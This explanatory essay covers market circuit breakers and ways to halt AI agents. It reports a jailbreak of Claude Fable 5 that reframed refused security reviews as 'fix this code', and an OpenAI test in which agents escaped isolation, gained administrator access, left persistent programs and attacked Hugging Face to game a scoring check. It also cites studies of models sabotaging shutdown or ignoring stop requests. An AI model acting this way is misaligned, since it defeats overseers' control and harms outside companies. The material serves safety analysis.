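### A thousand halts in one morning

The price bands for individual shares, in place by 2015, had their hardest test on 24 August that year, after fears about China's economy had set off a worldwide sell-off over the preceding days. According to the main findings of SEC staff, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the E-mini futures fell 5%, the most they were allowed to fall before the stock market opened, and trading in them stopped from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. SPY opened 5.2% down, was 7.8% down by 9:35, and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40.

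Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) had the most trouble. An ETF owns a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy the fund when it is cheap and sell the shares it contains, keeping the difference. That only works if they can price and trade the shares. The NYSE opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. (These shares also trade elsewhere, but the NYSE is where their main opening auction takes place.)

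A hypothetical fund's basket contains two shares, each of which closed at $50 on Friday. On Monday one trades at $45, the other has not opened, and someone offers the fund at $91. A buyer gains $2 if the second share opens at $48, making the basket worth $93, but loses $2 if it opens at $44, making the basket worth $89. Traders who cannot reliably sell the second share cannot lock in a profit, so it is safer for them to stay away. With few buyers left, the fund's price falls until it reaches the fund's own price band, and then trading in the fund halts too.

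Something like this happened on a large scale on August 24, when the number of shares that traders were offering to buy or sell near the current price fell by more than 90% for funds and similar products, compared with ordinary mornings. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. That is about three halts for each product affected, although 80% of such products had none. Gerig and Murphy found that the ETFs most closely correlated with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than the least correlated. Investors sell broad funds when they want to get out of the market quickly, so a common trigger affects those funds most.

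Many halts also delayed a recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points out that 60% of halts occurred while prices were rising from their lows. Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC committee that professional traders often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which led to further halts (SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*). The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* adds that limits on the auction price could leave a surplus of orders unfilled, which then pushed the price toward the next halt as soon as trading resumed. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* proposed extending a halt until such a surplus had cleared and making all exchanges reopen shares in the same way.

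The late openings and halts cannot explain all of the damage. Nadig notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 traded just as far below the value of its holdings, even though none of those companies has its main listing on the NYSE and Nasdaq opened on time. Panic selling and a lack of buyers would have caused some of the damage under any rules.

A market-wide halt would at least have stopped trading in the funds and their holdings together, but none was triggered. The circuit breaker depends on the official S&P 500 index, which used Friday's closing price for every NYSE company that had not yet opened there. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold, while SPY's holdings had lost 8% at current trading prices. Delays meant to protect individual shares had made the index an unreliable trigger for the safeguard protecting the whole market.

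### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its own market-wide breaker in January 2016, after steep falls in share prices the year before. If the CSI 300 index of large companies dropped 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and at 7% the market would close for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached both thresholds, and the market closed seven minutes after the first halt ended. On 7 January the index reached both thresholds again, and the session lasted half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The authorities suspended the breaker the same day.

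Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997. The Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%, which halted trading for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index reached the 550-point threshold that closed the market for the day. Regulators later replaced the thresholds with much wider ones.

Both cases look like examples of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell because a halt is near. If you need to sell shares today and the market may close in ten minutes, you sell now, which makes the closure more likely. In China, anyone who missed the chance to sell before the first halt knew that a further drop of two percentage points would end trading for the day.

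### A model of the magnet effect

Chen and colleagues show how the effect can arise without panic. Their model has two investors who disagree about what a share will pay at the end of the day. The more optimistic one borrows from the other to buy more shares. Both can trade continuously until the price falls by a set percentage, which closes the market for the rest of the day. Each investor maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, neither will accept any risk of losing everything.

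Without a breaker, the price is an average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth:

S = 1 / (w/S_O + (1 − w)/S_P).

Here S_O is the optimist's valuation, S_P is the pessimist's, and w is the optimist's fraction of total wealth. If the optimist has 90% of the wealth and values the share at $100, and the pessimist values it at $98, the price is about $99.80.

Now suppose the market is about to close. The optimist will not be able to sell if the news gets worse, and a large enough fall would wipe out anyone with a loan. So the optimist sells enough shares to repay the loan before the closure. The only possible buyer is the pessimist, who will pay no more than $98. The price drops by $1.80 although nothing about the company has changed. The optimist expects this drop and starts selling earlier, so the price falls faster as it approaches the threshold.

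The effect is larger when there are fewer pessimists. If each investor had half the wealth, the ordinary price would be $98.99, only about $1 above the pessimist's valuation.

In their main numerical example, Chen and colleagues set the threshold at a 5% fall and normal volatility (the typical size of a day's price movement) at 3%. The optimist again has 90% of the wealth, and the two valuations differ by 2% at the start of the day. Without a breaker, volatility never exceeds about 3.2%. With a breaker, volatility reaches 6% at the threshold a quarter of the way through the day. Three-quarters of the way through, it peaks at 4.5%, because a halt then would lock investors in for less time.

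Higher volatility makes a halt more likely. By a simple random-walk estimate, a price 1% above the threshold has about a 23% chance of reaching it within half an hour if daily volatility is 3%, and about a 42% chance if daily volatility is 4.5%. Regulators who set a threshold using data from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will trigger.

The model probably overstates the effect of a real American halt because its halt lasts the rest of the day, while a real one usually lasts 15 minutes. The model also lets the share's value fall by any amount during the closure, which is why the optimist has to repay the entire loan. When Chen and colleagues limit the possible fall, or add enough safe bonds for people to hold, the effect can weaken. It even reverses if the optimist is rich enough to own every share without borrowing. The model leaves out the main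 reasons for having a breaker, because its investors never panic or act on false information. The breaker does make days with a price range above 6% rarer in the model, which could spare some investors from forced sales.

### Evidence for and against the effect

The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reports data that support the model. According to Vereckey's account of the paper, the data were E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely. The model predicts this pattern, but bad news also lowers prices and raises volatility at the same time, so a partly similar pattern would appear without any breaker.

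Evidence from China is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their daily upper price limits during the market collapse. By one measure, the pull toward the limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the two January halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. By contrast, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed down as prices approached the limits on individual shares. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a price limit still allows trading at the limit price and is therefore milder than a closure.

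Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, examined nine circuit breaker events in six countries during the pandemic, in March 2020. They found less trading and greater stability as the halt approached in most of these events. The American breaker triggered four times that month, and prices never went on to reach the 13% threshold.

The magnet effect is probably real when the threshold is close to the market's ordinary movements, and weak or absent when it is far away. China, whose market had large daily swings, left two percentage points between the first halt and closure for the day, while the United States leaves 13. Chen similarly recommends wider thresholds for more volatile markets. Chen also doubts that the halts of March 2020 were needed, because there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" beforehand. Chen wants regulators to look for direct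 evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone.

### Why a market can be paused at all

Even the badly designed halts did limited harm, mainly because people need very little from the stock market in any given hour. Shops stay open, employers pay wages and hospitals treat patients while trading is stopped. Those who suffer are mostly people with loans or unfinished hedges, and a short halt gives their lenders little time to demand repayment. Stock markets also close every night and weekend, so lenders and traders already plan for hours without trading, though a halt comes at an unexpected time.

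An exchange can also impose the halt without anyone's cooperation. Distributed Simplex works only if every robot runs the fallback, whereas an exchange can refuse to match orders from a trading program that ignores the halt. The exchange has a complete record of the trades and can cancel some that were clearly mistakes. Few other populations of agents have a single point that every important action must pass through. Google DeepMind's proposed circuit breakers for an agent economy would have to work where agents deliver services as well as trade.

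The reopening procedure is in place before a halt begins, so traders know when the pause is due to end, how the auction will set the price, and where to send orders. In August 2015, the individual pauses worked as designed, but the market still struggled because the restarts were poorly coordinated and too few traders took part.

### Kill switches for AI trading agents

Circuit breakers designed for ordinary trading programs may be too slow for agents built on language models. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three such models a position in a stock and showed them a fake headline, and all three sold everything. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the price in every run, because all the sell orders arrived almost together. The Limit Up-Limit Down pause did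 not start in any of 300 headline runs, possibly because it requires the price to stay at the edge of its band for 15 seconds.

The agents could also worsen a crash they had not started. When 400 of them followed a model that sells as prices fall, a drop the size of the 2010 crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

Two controls outside the language model removed both effects. One freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the model to respond, and the other enforces a hard limit on losses. Keeping these controls outside the model fits the Simplex principle that the fallback must not depend on the component it replaces. Wang and Saxena recommend that a breached limit should halt the agent and leave its position unchanged, since hundreds of agents selling at their limits would create another crash. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed describes a halt that bypasses the model, and none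 of the seven with published code enforces a position limit outside it.

These simulations use near-identical agents, and a real market has more variety. Still, many agents in a real market could plausibly act on the same news. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents at the broker Robinhood by September 2026. They also cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

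Large institutions seem to be moving more slowly. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said investors were mostly using AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents lead to herding. They are also considering whether markets need a kill switch for faulty AI models, but have not yet chosen a design.

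It is hard to decide whether such a switch should stop only the AI agents or everyone. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. If AI agents come to provide much of that supply, switching them off while people and older programs keep trading could leave the market without buyers, as happened to many funds in August 2015. Halting everyone avoids that problem but shuts out the human buyers who might have noticed that the headline was fake.

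## The withdrawal of two Claude models from all users in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, under pressure from the US government, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 from all users. This is the closest thing so far to a global halt for AI agents. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the model did not return worldwide until 1 July. Some of the agents running on Fable 5 never stopped, but switched to a weaker model in the middle of their work, which caused other problems.

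### From the first phone call to the cut-off

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

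On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline of the next day. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, they called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic received a written export-control directive at 5:21 p.m., and users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m., more than four hours later.

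The programmer Willison (2026) timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model still replied just before 9:58 p.m., but at 9:59 the script received an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. According to IsDown (2026), a site that collects companies' outage notices, Anthropic had posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m., so users who saw it had about an hour's warning.

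### The dispute over the bypass

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and described the method in a statement that the blogger thezvi quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps.

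Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws other public models could also find. The company argued that recalling a model for such a reason would halt nearly all new releases if regulators applied the same standard to everyone. Its later tests support the comparison with other models. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

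Officials thought the company was overconfident. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) adds, citing a US official, that the government ran its own tests and that two federal agencies rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate.

Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a method that got routine help from it might also have got dangerous help. Anthropic's comparison shows that the results in the report were ordinary, but it doesn't rule out more dangerous results from the same method. thezvi, who thinks there was no real bypass, proposes testing this by trying the method on a flaw that only Mythos could exploit. On the published evidence, the technical case for an emergency looks weak. Even so, thezvi thinks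 Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and argued afterwards.

### Why the stop covered everyone

The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to the models, including its own foreign employees. It did not order a shutdown, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off all users to comply.

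The government wanted the models taken offline. When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that this would have to happen, Lutnick replied that it was the goal. Better identity checks might therefore only have led to a broader order.

Nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from harmless ones. An American can misuse a bypass as easily as anyone else, and most foreign users were doing harmless work. An agent's nationality is barely defined, since an agent owned by an American company may be working for a customer in France.

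Anthropic and the government later used two better dividing lines. On 26 June the government allowed named organisations, including their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. A provider can check an account against a list much more easily than it can check a user's nationality. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 and the rest go through as normal, which is a form of graduated containment. But Anthropic trained that classifier only after the order, and a provider needs its dividing lines ready before a stop is ordered if it is to avoid a global halt.

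### What happened to running work

Programs that requested Fable 5 by name began to fail. GitHub (2026) suspended the model in its coding assistant, Copilot, but kept the other Claude models available. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify, a web-hosting company, posted a notice about failing requests nearly six and a half hours after the cut-off. Other companies had automatic substitutes. The software vendor Cosmic reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it moved all its customers' Fable 5 agents to Opus 4.8 with "zero downtime". This is the company's own account, and it covers only whether the agents kept running, not whether they worked as well as before.

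The most detailed account of running agents comes from Gene Kim, who writes about keeping large software systems reliable. According to O'Reilly, Kim had built a personal archive of screenshots, videos and meetings, run by several long-lived agents across about 50 code repositories. On the evening of 12 June, the agents responsible for the main decisions switched to Opus 4.8 mid-conversation. Kim rushed to turn off their scheduled jobs, but one still ran at three in the morning.

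Hardly any of the failures were obvious, and the dashboard stayed green. One agent signed its log entries as Fable all day while it was running on Opus. A change went into the main code marked "ratified" although nobody had ratified it.

Kim recovered within a few hours using documentation that Fable 5 had written but never filed. Two fresh Opus 4.8 agents, given only those documents, stabilised the system. So Opus 4.8 could run the system, although it could not take over from Fable 5 halfway through a conversation.

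This was one person's private project, and there is little public evidence of more serious harm. The timing probably limited the damage. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) cites the research firm Forrester's judgement that direct losses were small because companies had had only 72 hours to build on Fable 5. The same order a year after release could have done far more damage.

Security teams may have lost more than most users. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers could make full use of similar models. Some teams still had a partial fallback. OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* reports that firms including Cisco kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview.

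### Another model as the fallback

Opus 4.8 served as a fallback controller in Kim's system, but it is just a less capable language model, and nobody had shown that it would keep the agents safe.

For example, the command-line tool on which the whole project depended had an out-of-date help message, which made it look as if a working command did not exist. Fable 5 would check the source code, conclude that the message was wrong and run the command anyway. Opus 4.8 read the message and stopped. This small fault had done no harm while Fable 5 was in charge, so nobody had a reason to fix it.

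The robots in the Simplex proofs cannot lose their fallback in this way, because an advanced controller can steer a robot but not redesign it. But Fable 5 wrote the tools its substitute would have to use, and each new tool could shrink the recoverable set while everything still seemed to work. Kim had noticed this problem before the withdrawal, when Fable 5 refused a task and handed it to Opus, which could not operate the tools.

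Kim had also heard, a day before the cut-off, that Fable 5 would become unavailable in ten days, and had started to prepare a test. A fresh Opus session would get only the code and documentation, and would have to complete a set of tasks without help. This is a practical way to check whether a system of agents is still recoverable, and an owner could repeat it whenever the stronger model changes something important.

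The new classifier creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because every blocked request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. It notifies the user when a request is rerouted, but if an agent is working overnight, there may be nobody to read the notice.

Owners can also choose a substitute in advance. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a setting that switches to a chosen fallback model for the rest of a session if the main model is not found. This is useful when work must continue, but an error message may be safer than an unnoticed switch if the work can wait.

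### Room for everyone who switches

A substitute also needs spare capacity. Suppose four equally popular models each run at 70% of capacity, and one is withdrawn. If its users spread evenly over the other three, each runs at about 93% and can serve everyone. If they all move to the same model, demand on it reaches 140% of its capacity, and two requests in seven must wait or fail. In June, Anthropic's error message and Cosmic's automatic switch both sent users to Opus 4.8.

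Withdrawing a model at least frees the computers that ran it, so Anthropic could probably give some of them to Opus 4.8. Reassigning them takes time, however, while an agent can switch models in seconds.

Opus 4.8 returned errors for 12 minutes, starting four minutes after Willison's script failed, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). IsDown lists six incidents naming Opus 4.8 in the two weeks before the withdrawal and five in the four days after it. IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that paying users received "overloaded" errors for 1.7 hours on 17 June. Many users switching from the withdrawn models would explain this pattern, but the numbers are small and no notice gives that as the cause.

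Some users may have left for other providers. *Quantitative Analysis* examines traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% two weeks later, though its absolute traffic fell by only about 5%. The share of GLM, a Chinese family of models, rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. The analysis attributes much of this shift to the withdrawal, but its daily figures suggest that a new GLM model may explain GLM's growth. GLM's traffic was below its earlier average in the three days after the cut-off, then jumped on 16 June, when the new model came out.

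### Outages as unplanned halts

Ordinary outages also stop models without warning, but they are usually much shorter. IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that on 16 June, all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models returned errors for about 10% of requests for 37 minutes, and Opus 4.8 continued to do so for another 80 minutes. That night, a faulty configuration change removed most of the advanced models from Copilot for a little over an hour. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) reports that staff ended the outage by reversing the change.

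When 10% of requests fail, the best fallback is usually to try again. An agent that needs 50 successful requests would get through without an error only about once in 200 attempts. If it can try each request up to three times, and the errors are independent, it finishes about 95% of the time. (Retries add to the load, so they can prolong an outage caused by too much demand.)

Retrying a withdrawn model is useless. Users also didn't know how long they would have to wait, so it was hard to decide whether to rebuild their agents. In mid-June, prediction markets gave about a 55% chance that Fable 5 would be back by 1 July.

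The two outages also show that substitutes can fail together. Someone who had moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, with Sonnet in reserve, still depended on one provider. Copilot users had several models to choose from, but a single change removed most of them. A substitute from a different company, reached through a different service, gives better protection. Alex Stamos, a security expert, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with providers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models, which they can run on hardware they choose.

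Kim later tried OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and found that prompts and skills carried over with almost no effort. This is encouraging, but moving instructions to a new model is easier than moving a half-finished task.

### The return in stages

Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because its users were few and already known. More than 100 American companies and institutions were on the list (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services worldwide, with the large cloud platforms to follow.

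Anthropic also limited demand at first by letting subscribers spend no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Willison reports that the company wanted to gauge demand and computing capacity before offering more. The limit worked roughly like a queue for data centres returning to the grid.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the process as a structured reopening that depended on evidence, something current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. But the two sides worked out the conditions as they went along. A stock exchange publishes its reopening procedure before it halts trading, whereas Fable 5's users did not know what Anthropic had to prove or when a decision would come.

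After Fable 5 was restored, Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 until somebody switched them back. This gives owners time to check that an agent still works with Fable 5, and it keeps the agents from all switching back at once. But an owner who never learned of the first switch may leave an agent on Opus 4.8 indefinitely.

After Fable 5 returned, it also failed in a new way. Anthropic had planned to charge usage credits for the model after an introductory period. On 17 July, a mistaken credit requirement stopped users from selecting it for about 1.2 hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026).

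## The OpenAI agents whose activity resumed after a halt

OpenAI could stop the agents without inconveniencing customers, because the agents were only taking a test. It first halted them in early July 2026, when it paused a set of cybersecurity tests, shut down a server the agents had misused, and replaced it with an empty one. Two days later, newly started agents were misusing the replacement. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

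Two reports from August 2026 describe the incident. OpenAI's technical report covers all of it, including the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and the agents made mistakes, so they are less sure of the details than they would like. They did not check OpenAI's account of its response, so the details of the final shutdown come only from the company.

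### The first halt and the restart

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all installed software from the same server. Since May, agents in training runs had been leaving notes for one another on that server.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, and said the run did not need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the server late on 4 July. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. An empty replacement server was running by 6 July.

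The tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight, agents reached the open internet, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

The halt prevented attacks while it lasted because the agents weren't running, but it failed at the restart. The stricter definition of a recoverable state also covers the restart.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But stopping the run on 27 June would probably only have delayed the problem. The July halt went further, with credentials revoked and the server empty, but the activity still resumed.

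### What a halt leaves behind

Halting a population of software agents leaves none running, but it does not change the model they run on, the tasks they will get next, the data they have stored or anything they have done on other people's computers.

Some of the behaviour persisted in the model itself. The agent that started the main message board in July had no information about any earlier one. However, OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the attack was in training while the first board was in use. In rare cases, agents in training had learned to communicate through improvised channels, and the training reinforced this tendency, which deleting the old messages could not remove.

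The incentive to cheat also remained after the restart, because OpenAI gave new agents the same test, ExploitGym. No model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. An agent with an impossible task can succeed only by cheating. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. According to METR, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to find out how the test was scored. They were trying to get around a scoring program that they believed would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had no such check.

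Agents also left things for later agents to use. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Others set up scripts that would send information to the board after their own runs had ended. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. They could create new credentials whenever they needed them, so deleting one account would not have kept them out.

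The agents also affected other companies' machines. On 11 July an agent installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. If OpenAI had stopped all its agents that evening, the program could have kept running, and the next agent to find it could have used it.

### Two partial stops during the attack

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why they stopped, but thinks some outside process probably ended them. Activity then fell sharply, but the attack continued because the remaining agents still had the stolen credentials and the shared notes. Almost a day later, some of them copied private source code from Hugging Face.

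Hugging Face used a different kind of stop on 13 July, when it cut off the intruders' access. Perez points out that it did this without knowing where they came from. Some of the agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and one told the board that this line of work was dead. Cutting off access ended the attack without shutting down any agents.

But it protected only Hugging Face, and OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July and contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. The two companies connected the breach to the agents on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere.

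By then, agents had also broken into more of OpenAI's own systems. An alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

### What a complete stop had to cover

The final shutdown took ten days and involved several organisations. The table combines OpenAI's account with METR's.

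| What had to stop or go | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents | OpenAI | It began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by 20 July |
| Shared messages and files | OpenAI | It disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, then removed the server from the research environment |
| Accounts and access inside OpenAI | OpenAI | It removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems |
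| The research models | OpenAI | It reported the whole family shut down by 23 July, but found another version and shut it down on 29 July |
| The incentive to cheat | OpenAI and ExploitGym's developers | OpenAI withdrew the test |
| Stolen credentials and programs at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It cut off access on 13 July |
| A hijacked workspace at Modal, a cloud provider | Modal and its customer | Hugging Face asked Modal to lock the agents out |
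| Files in a user's account at an unnamed storage service | The service and the account's owner | OpenAI arranged to preserve the files and remove them from public view |
| Flaws in the server software | JFrog, which makes it | OpenAI reported the flaws and worked with JFrog to test the fixes |

No single organisation could have done all of this. OpenAI could stop the agents but could not clean up Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face could do the reverse. (The laws on stopping AI mostly do not settle who has authority when control is divided like this.)

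The order of these steps also matters. If staff revoke stolen credentials while agents still hold the key for making new ones, the agents can make more. If staff restart the tests before they know what earlier agents left behind, the new agents may find it first. Finding everything a fault has reached is hard to do by hand, and *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would trace it automatically.

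OpenAI is now building tools that can halt all tests of a given type, or all tests that use a given kind of agent. When a severe alert arrives, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that stops a test automatically if nobody responds. This moves the default towards stopping, as in Simplex.

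Half an hour is probably short enough for an incident like this one. The agents would exchange about 300 messages in that time at July's average rate, but they needed almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several of the company's clusters. But the new tools mainly speed up the first row of the table. OpenAI says it will clarify who has to approve the restart, but the report does not list what that person must check.

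### Will agents stop when told to?

All of these stops were imposed on the agents from outside. Messaging every agent to stop would be much simpler, if agents could be relied on to obey. In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues found that several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a gentler case in June. An agent had to check a server's disk space, memory and load. After its second command, the server's reply included a notice that automated agents must stop at once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in none of 20, though both are older models.

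In a related test, Munirathinam put the notice either in the server's reply or directly into the conversation. GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o never mentioned it when it was in the server's reply. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it every time, but only after finishing the task. So making a stop signal more visible does not necessarily make an agent obey it.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October. The researchers inserted a request to stop at various points in records of agents at work and observed how the model responded. In the main tests, the agent could ask the surrounding software to verify the request's digital signature, which showed whether the request came from the agent's real operator. They also ran the tests without this option. In a third test, they hid a fake stop request in a file or query result that the agent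 had to read, and the right response was to keep working.

The results for command-line tasks were:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
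| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The signature check made a large difference for most models. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of unsigned requests but obeyed every request when it could check the signature. This suggests that much of the apparent resistance to shutdown is reasonable doubt about who is asking. Without a check, a model that stops readily for its operator may also stop for anyone who can plant a sentence in a file. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of the fake requests, so an attacker could have used fake requests to halt a population of such agents.

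Some agents carried on even after verifying the signature, so doubt does not explain every case. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. A short delay like this could be safer for an agent halfway through a payment, but an operator would want to decide that in advance.

Most agents that ignored a request on these command-line tasks kept working without openly refusing, so an operator who counted only refusals would greatly overestimate how many had stopped.

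Small failure rates also add up in a large population. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, failed to stop 0.3% of the time. If 1,200 agents each independently had that chance of continuing, about four would be expected to continue, and the chance that all of them stopped would be only about 3%. The true failure rate for the July agents could be much higher, because most of them ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and which Biyani and colleagues did not test.

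They also tested agents one at a time, whereas the agents in July had to weigh instructions from one another. METR found that the July agents had developed their own stop signals, such as "HOLD" and "VETO", which they often followed and sometimes ignored. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose, although METR found one that seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature. Some agents risked failing their own tasks because others on the board asked them to. If an operator had asked an agent to stop, a peer might have asked it to continue, and no published experiment shows which request it would have followed.

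Munirathinam also tested enforcement by wrapping six models in software that read every result before the agent did and ended the run as soon as a stop notice appeared. The software stopped all 120 runs that had a notice and none of the 60 that didn't. When the same models received the notice without the wrapper, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs. The wrapper's perfect score follows from its design, because the agent never gets a turn in which it could decide to continue.

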